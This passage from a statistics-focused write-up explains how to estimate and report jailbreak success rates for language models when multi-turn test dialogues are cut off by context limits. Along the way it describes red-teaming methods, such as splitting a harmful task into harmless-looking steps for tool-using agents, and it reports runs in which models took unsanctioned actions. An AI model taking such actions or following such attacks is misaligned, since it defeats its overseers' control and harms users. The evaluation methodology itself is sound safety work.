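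The rule also affected Gemini's rank. Lee and Kang's main measure is the share of replies with acceptable content but a faulty code-block boundary. Gemini had the second-highest rate of the nine models, at 49.9% of the 1,895 replies that remained in the main part. If the 265 excluded replies had stayed in the denominator without counting as faulty, its rate would have been about 43.8%, the fourth-highest and almost level with GPT-4o's 43.3%.

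Lee and Kang dropped a tenth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, because the cap had cut off 19.2% of its replies. They explain that the smaller sample would have weakened the comparisons, but they don't give a threshold that would justify dropping this model and keeping one with 12.0% of its replies cut off. They released the dropped model's results, so readers can check what difference the decision made.

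Long replies could distort a multi-turn jailbreak test much more than the test in LatentMD. In LatentMD, each prompt gets one reply, so a long reply uses up only its own allowance. In a dialogue, a long reply also leaves less room for all the later turns.

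## Estimating and reporting success rates when dialogues are cut off

When a dialogue hits the context limit, the simplest remedy is to raise the limit and run the dialogue again. Sometimes the tester can't, because the model is already using its largest window or the money has run out. The outcome of the attack then stays unknown, and the tester has to work out how much it could change the success rate.

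### Worst-case bounds

The safest method makes no assumption about the missing outcomes. The tester calculates the attack success rate (ASR) twice, first counting every unresolved dialogue as a failed attack and then counting every one as a success. If s of n dialogues succeeded and m are unresolved, the two results are:

lower bound = s / n

upper bound = (s + m) / n

The rate these dialogues would have reached with enough room must lie somewhere between them. The gap is m/n, the unresolved share.

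Any-turn scoring counts an attack as successful if any reply is unsafe, so a cut-off dialogue is unresolved only if it had no unsafe reply before the limit. Final-turn scoring leaves every cut-off dialogue unresolved, which widens the gap between the lowest and highest possible success rates.

The long agent runs in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, from the UK AI Security Institute, show how much the gap can differ between models. The investigators didn't use compaction, and three models reached the one-million-token limit in at least some runs:

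| Model | Runs that hit the limit | Largest possible gap between the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 153 of 200 | 76.5 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6 of 500 | 1.2 points |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2 of 300 | 0.7 points |

The investigators counted the runs that included particular unsanctioned actions. One of these actions occurred in 11 of Opus 4.8's 200 runs, so the lower bound on its rate is 5.5%. The upper bound depends on how many of those 11 runs were among the 153 that hit the limit, which the investigators don't report. If all 11 were, 142 runs are unresolved and the upper bound is 153 out of 200, or 76.5%. If none were, all 153 are unresolved and the upper bound is 164 out of 200, or 82%.

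Another action occurred in 54 of the 200 runs. Its lower bound is 27%, and its upper bound is between 76.5% and 100%.

The investigators suspect that longer runs with compaction would have raised Opus 4.8's rates. Its rates for these two actions were 27% and 5.5%, while the other models' rates were closer together, and the investigators suggest that the context limit may explain the difference. If Opus 4.8 had followed the other models' pattern, its lower rate would have been nearer 27%. This estimate is far more informative than an upper bound of about 80%, but it is a guess based on other models, and the 27% itself comes from runs that mostly hit the limit.

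The bounds also don't include sampling error. If the 200 runs were independent, a 95% interval around the lower bound would start at about 3%, and one around the higher of the two upper bounds would end at about 87%, so the data rule out very little.

### When the missing runs are too few to matter

A quick check is to compare the unresolved share with the ordinary margin of error. For a rate r measured on n runs, the 95% margin is about:

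1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n)

With 500 runs and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is 4.4 points either way. Opus 5's unresolved share is at most 1.2 points, which would hardly matter by comparison. With 200 runs, the margin is 6.9 points, and Opus 4.8's possible gap is eleven times as large.

The check is stricter for rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 5 of 500 runs, and 6 others hit the context limit. The bounds are 1% and 2.2%, so the unresolved runs could more than double the rate. That 1.2-point gap is larger than the margin of error around 1%, which is 0.9 points. The same gap would be negligible for an attack that works half the time.

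The same check applies when the dialogue is complete but its label is missing. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, look for test items that a model passes about half the time. They measure the difficulty of newly generated items by running each one 40 times on each of nine models, leaving out any judgment the software can't read.

Suppose a model passes an item 20 times, fails it 16 times, and has 4 unreadable judgments. The pass rate is 56% if those 4 are left out, 50% if they all count as failures, and 60% if they all count as passes. With 40 tries, the 95% margin is about 15 points either way, so the missing labels add less uncertainty than chance does. But if the judge gives unreadable judgments most often on one model's long answers, the error will recur across items and won't average out.

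To compare two models, the tester can start with the success rates that count unresolved dialogues as failures. The model with the lower rate looks safer, and this ranking holds within the sample if the difference between the rates is larger than that model's unresolved share. For the invented models X and Y, the rates were 25% and 20%, but half of Y's dialogues were unresolved. Y's rate could be anywhere from 20% to 70%, so the comparison is undecided.

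### Hazard and survival

Worst-case bounds discard useful information about how far each dialogue got. They treat a dialogue that hit the limit at turn 28 of 30 the same as one that hit it at turn 3, though the first had almost finished. Survival analysis uses this information. Medical researchers apply the method to studies in which some patients leave early or are still alive when the study ends.

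In a jailbreak test, the event of interest is the model's first unsafe reply. If observation stops before that reply, the dialogue is censored, and the tester knows only that the attack hadn't succeeded by then.

The hazard at turn t is the chance that the attack succeeds at that turn, given that it hasn't succeeded before. The tester estimates it as:

h(t) = first successes at turn t / dialogues that reached turn t without a success

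The survival curve S(t) is the share of dialogues that would still have no unsafe reply after turn t. It comes from multiplying the chances of getting through each turn:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

The any-turn ASR by turn t is 1 − S(t). If the hazard is 10% at the first turn and 20% at the second, the survival curve falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the ASR is 28%. Adding the hazards would give 30%, which is too high because the 20% hazard applies only to the 90% of dialogues in which the attack failed at the first turn.

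The Kaplan–Meier estimate is this calculation applied to censored data. Each dialogue counts in the denominator for every turn it completes, but not for later turns. A dialogue that hits the limit after turn 19 contributes 19 turns of evidence, and no one has to label it a success or a failure.

### One hundred dialogues, four success rates

Suppose a tester runs 100 dialogues of up to 10 turns each. Twenty attacks succeed by the end of turn 5. Another 40 dialogues then hit the context limit, which leaves 40 still running. Of those, 10 succeed by turn 10.

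| Turns | Dialogues at the start | Successes | Chance of no success | Survival so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 100 | 20 | 80% | 80% |
| 6–10 | 40 | 10 | 75% | 80% × 75% = 60% |

The Kaplan–Meier ASR is 40%. The other rules give different answers from the same data:

| Method | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Count the 40 as failed attacks | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| Kaplan–Meier | 1 − 0.80 × 0.75 | 40% |
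| Exclude the 40 | 30 / 60 | 50% |
| Count the 40 as successes | 70 / 100 | 70% |

Kaplan–Meier in effect assumes that the 40 censored dialogues would have succeeded at the same 25% rate as the 40 that continued, which adds 10 successes to the 30 the tester saw. Excluding the censored dialogues assumes that they would have succeeded 50% of the time, which is the rate for all the other 60 dialogues, including those that succeeded early.

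The estimate needs a margin of error too. Greenwood's formula, which Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) use in *Helpful to a Fault*, adds up a term for each period. With n dialogues at the start of a period and d successes in it, the standard error is:

S × √(sum of d / (n(n − d)))

Here the two terms are 20/(100 × 80) and 10/(40 × 30), and the standard error is 6.2 percentage points. It would have been 4.9 points if all 100 dialogues had been completed and 40 had succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the ASR is 29% to 53%, calculated using a transformation that keeps the limits between 0% and 100%.

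That interval accounts only for random variation. It assumes that the censored dialogues resemble the others, and it can be far too narrow if they don't. It also assumes that the dialogues are independent. If several share an objective, as with the four wordings of each harmful task that Talokar and colleagues tested, the tester can get a more accurate interval by resampling whole objectives.

#### When 30% is the right answer

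If the product also ends the conversation at this limit, 30% is the correct ASR, and there is nothing missing to estimate.

A competing event is one that prevents the event of interest from happening. In a study of cancer deaths, a fatal car crash is a competing event because the patient can't later die of cancer. Treating that patient as censored would give an estimate of what the cancer death rate would be if there were no other causes of death. Kaplan–Meier likewise estimates what the chatbot's ASR would be without the context limit, which is useful for comparing models but not for predicting this product's actual ASR.

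#### Comparing models at the same turn

A survival curve also helps when one model's dialogues run longer than another's. The hypothetical models A and B seemed to differ, with ASRs of 60% and 44%, only because A's dialogues reached turn 30 and B's stopped at turn 19. At turn 19, both have an ASR of 44%.

The comparison is fair if few of either model's dialogues hit the limit before that turn. It doesn't show how the models compare later, because B's curve stops at turn 19.

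A tester could extend the curve by assuming a formula for the hazard, but would have no data to check that formula beyond the last observed turn. For B, three different assumptions give the same curve up to turn 19 but different ASRs at turn 30. If the hazard stayed at 3%, the ASR would be 60%. If the hazard fell to 1% after turn 19 because only the hardest attacks remained, the ASR would be 50%. If it rose to 6% after turn 19 because the attack was building towards a decisive request, the ASR would be 72%.

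### What recent studies censor

Researchers have begun to apply survival analysis to dialogues with language models, but the clearest examples involve a turn budget or something similar rather than a token limit.

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) studied how long nine models keep answering correctly under pressure. Each dialogue starts with a factual question, followed by up to eight messages that try to change the model's answer, for example by claiming expertise or being rude. The event is the first wrong answer, so the study tests consistency, not safety. It kept only dialogues with a correct first answer, and treated those still correct after eight rounds as censored.

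They then tested which features of a dialogue predict an early failure. A sudden change of subject from one message to the next raised the hazard of failure, while more total change over the dialogue was associated with a lower hazard. They suggest that models adapt in conversations that continue through several changes without a failure.

Part of that second result could be an artefact. If the total stops growing when the model fails, dialogues that last longer will automatically have higher totals because they have more time to accumulate changes. A tester who uses the final token count to predict jailbreaks would have the same problem. The token count at each turn is a safer predictor because the tester can compare dialogues that have reached the same turn.

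Li and colleagues also fitted three standard formulas for the time to failure. On held-out dialogues, all three were almost equally good at ranking which would fail sooner, scoring 0.872 to 0.874, where 0.5 is guessing. These scores are reassuring for the first eight turns, but they give a tester little reason to prefer one formula for predicting turn 30.

Talokar and colleagues studied jailbreaks of agents with tools. The attacker splits a harmful task into steps that look innocent. It tries up to ten plans for each task, with up to ten turns per plan, and stops at the first success. The researchers measure time in plans instead of turns, and treat a task as censored if all ten plans fail.

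The discovery curve is one minus the survival curve. It can be summarised in one number by adding up the share of tasks jailbroken within one plan, within two plans, and so on up to ten. Suppose an attack succeeds on half of the tasks, always with the second plan. The sum is 9 × 0.5 = 4.5. For an attack that succeeds on half of the tasks but always with the ninth plan, the sum is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. Both attacks have an ASR of 50%, but the first succeeds much sooner.

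They also use hazard ratios to compare attacks in different languages. A ratio of 0.5 means half the chance of a first success at each plan. Relative to English, the 95% interval for the ratio was 0.44 to 0.74 for attacks on Qwen3-Next in Telugu and 1.18 to 2.08 for attacks on Gemini 3 Flash in Urdu. A token limit would complicate such comparisons, because the same message can take more tokens in one language than in another and so fill the window sooner.

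If the context window fills up after six of a plan's ten turns, measuring time in plans hides the four missing turns. Unless the software records the cutoff separately, the plan counts as an ordinary failure and lowers the estimated hazard.

In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models that read both images and text to resist multi-turn attacks, and they report that training moves failures to later turns. Their test dialogues were planned to have between one and ten turns. This isn't a token limit, but it affects what a late failure means, because only the longer dialogues can have one. Dividing failures at each turn by the number of dialogues that reached it would take this into account. Their main multi-turn scores instead average over turns that meet both a safety and a helpfulness threshold, so they don't measure the failure rate at each turn.

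The studies by Li and colleagues and Talokar and colleagues censor at one fixed point, after eight rounds or ten plans. When nothing is censored earlier, Kaplan–Meier adds information about timing, but its final ASR is exactly successes divided by attempts. These results therefore don't show how well the method handles dialogues that hit a token limit at different turns.

### Why a token limit is different

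The Kaplan–Meier estimator works if censoring is uninformative. This means that, among dialogues with no success by a given turn, those censored at that point would have been as likely to succeed later as those that continue. A turn budget meets this condition because it stops every dialogue at the same turn, whatever the target has written.

Kaplan–Meier assumes that dialogues cut off at a given turn would have gone on to succeed at the same rate as those that continued. A token limit probably violates this assumption, because it stops the dialogues with the most text. If replies are long because the target is engaging with the attacker's story and is close to giving way, the limit removes the most promising attacks and Kaplan–Meier underestimates the attack success rate (ASR). If they are long because the target explains each refusal, the estimate is too high.

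The tester can find out how much this matters by varying the assumption. In the example with 100 dialogues, 25% of those that continued past turn 5 succeeded by turn 10. The censored dialogues could have done better or worse:

| Success rate assumed for the 40 censored dialogues | Compared with the dialogues that continued | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None succeed | 30% |
| 12.5% | Half as often | 35% |
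| 25% | Equally often | 40% |
| 50% | Twice as often | 50% |
| 100% | Four times as often | 70% |

The first and last rows give the worst-case bounds, and the middle row gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate. A reader who thinks the censored dialogues were between half and twice as promising as the others can take 35% to 50% as a reasonable range.

This also lets the tester check a particular conclusion. Suppose another model has an ASR of 45% and no censored dialogues. The first model is more vulnerable only if the attack would have succeeded in more than 15 (37.5%) of its 40 censored dialogues. That threshold is 1.5 times the success rate among the dialogues that continued. The tester can then look for evidence on whether such a difference is plausible, for instance in the judge's scores before the limit.

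### Reweighting the dialogues that continued

If the tester has recorded something that predicts both censoring and success, they can adjust the estimate for it. Inverse-probability weighting does this by giving extra weight to dialogues that continued when most similar ones were cut off. If a quarter of a group stays under observation, each remaining dialogue counts four times, to represent itself and three missing ones.

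In the same example, 80 dialogues had no success after turn 5. Suppose half of them had short replies up to then and half had long ones:

| Replies so far | Dialogues | Continued | Later successes | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 40 | 30 | 6 | 40/30 | 8 |
| Long | 40 | 10 | 4 | 40/10 | 16 |

The weighted total is 24 later successes. Adding the 20 early ones gives an ASR of 44%, compared with 40% from plain Kaplan–Meier. The weighted figure is higher because attacks worked more often in dialogues with long replies, and the limit had removed most of those dialogues.

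Weighting each dialogue by one divided by its chance of continuing works only if every kind of dialogue has some chance of continuing. Under a limit of 32,000 tokens, a dialogue that would need 32,100 for its next turn has no chance, so its weight would be one divided by zero. A dialogue that needs 31,900 tokens is certain to continue, so its weight is one and it represents only itself. Because the software compares a known total with a fixed limit, dialogues with the same total either all continue or are all cut off.

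The example avoided this difficulty by dividing replies roughly into "short" and "long". Within the long group, the 10 dialogues that continued presumably had somewhat shorter replies than the 30 that didn't. Using the 10 to represent the 30 is reasonable if a few hundred tokens don't affect the attack, but not if the target began to comply in those tokens.

Recording length more precisely makes the dialogues within each group more alike but leaves fewer of them to reweight. If only one dialogue in a group of 50 continues, its weight is 50, and its outcome decides the result for all 50. If none continues, the tester has nothing to reweight. Many testers limit the largest weights to keep the estimate steady, but this brings back some of the bias they were trying to remove.

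Past the last turn that fits, then, reweighting can't replace the missing observations. The tester needs at least some dialogues with more room.

### Varying the limit on purpose

The most direct way to test the assumption is to run the dialogues with a generous limit and then analyse them as if the limit had been lower. The tester scores the complete dialogues, then cuts each one off after the turn at which it would have exceeded the lower limit and applies Kaplan–Meier to what remains. Comparing this estimate with the outcomes of the complete dialogues shows how far off it is.

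Suppose the 40 dialogues censored in the example had continued under a larger limit, and 18 had succeeded by turn 10. The true ASR would be 48%, while Kaplan–Meier gives 40%. The estimate is too low because, for this attack and model, the lower limit cut off dialogues that were more likely to succeed. Of those dialogues, 45% succeeded after turn 5, compared with 25% of the others still running at that point.

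This shortcut is valid only when the lower limit would have ended the dialogue and the software doesn't tell the model how much room is left. If the software would have trimmed or summarised the history instead, the target would have written different replies, so the tester has to run those dialogues separately.

If running every dialogue with a large limit costs too much, evaluators can choose the limit for each dialogue at random before it starts. For example, 40 of 200 dialogues might get a limit of 128,000 tokens and the other 160 a limit of 32,000. The attacker and judge would have ample context in both groups.

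Random assignment solves the problem of zero chances by giving every dialogue a 20% chance of receiving the larger limit. A dialogue that passes 32,000 tokens under the larger limit gets a weight of 5, the highest needed, while one that ends before 32,000 tokens gets a weight of 1 under either limit. The target's replies don't affect which limit a dialogue gets, so the dialogues that continue past 32,000 tokens are a fair sample of all those that would have done so with enough room.

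The tester can also apply Kaplan–Meier to the 160 dialogues with the smaller limit and compare the result with the plain ASR of the other 40. But 40 dialogues give a standard error of about 8 percentage points for a rate near 45%, so this comparison would reveal only a large bias. Scoring the same dialogues under two limits is more sensitive, because the attacks don't vary between the two results.

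A tester using the model's largest window can only test lower limits. With Opus 4.8, for instance, the tester could use runs that stayed within a million tokens to check how well an estimate made at 500,000 tokens predicts what happens by a million. An accurate prediction would make it more plausible that the method also works beyond a million tokens, but wouldn't prove it, because runs that outgrow the largest window may differ from the others.

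### What to report

Readers can judge the effect of the limit, and recalculate the rate under another rule, if a paper gives the following:

- **Configured limits.** The limit in force for the target, the attacker and the judge, along with the room reserved for each reply. The advertised context window isn't enough.
- **Overflow policy.** Whether the software rejects, trims or summarises the dialogue, what it always keeps, and which software version and settings produced that behaviour. The result of a marker test belongs here too.
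- **Token counts.** The median and the largest number of input tokens per dialogue, counted separately for the three roles, and the number of turns that fitted.
- **Stop reasons by model.** How many dialogues ended in success, reached the turn budget, hit a context limit or stopped because of an error. A total across all models would hide a case like Opus 4.8.
- **The estimand.** Whether the rate describes a product that includes the limit or the model with enough room, and by which turn.
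- **Results under at least two rules.** The worst-case bounds are the best pair when the paper can give only one. A Kaplan–Meier estimate can go between them, with the number of dialogues still running at each turn.

A paper could report the results for the 100 dialogues above in two sentences: "By turn 10, 30 attacks had succeeded, 30 dialogues had used every turn without a success, and 40 had hit the target's context limit after turn 5. The ASR is 30% when the limit is treated as part of the system, and would be between 30% and 70% without the limit (Kaplan–Meier estimate 40%)."
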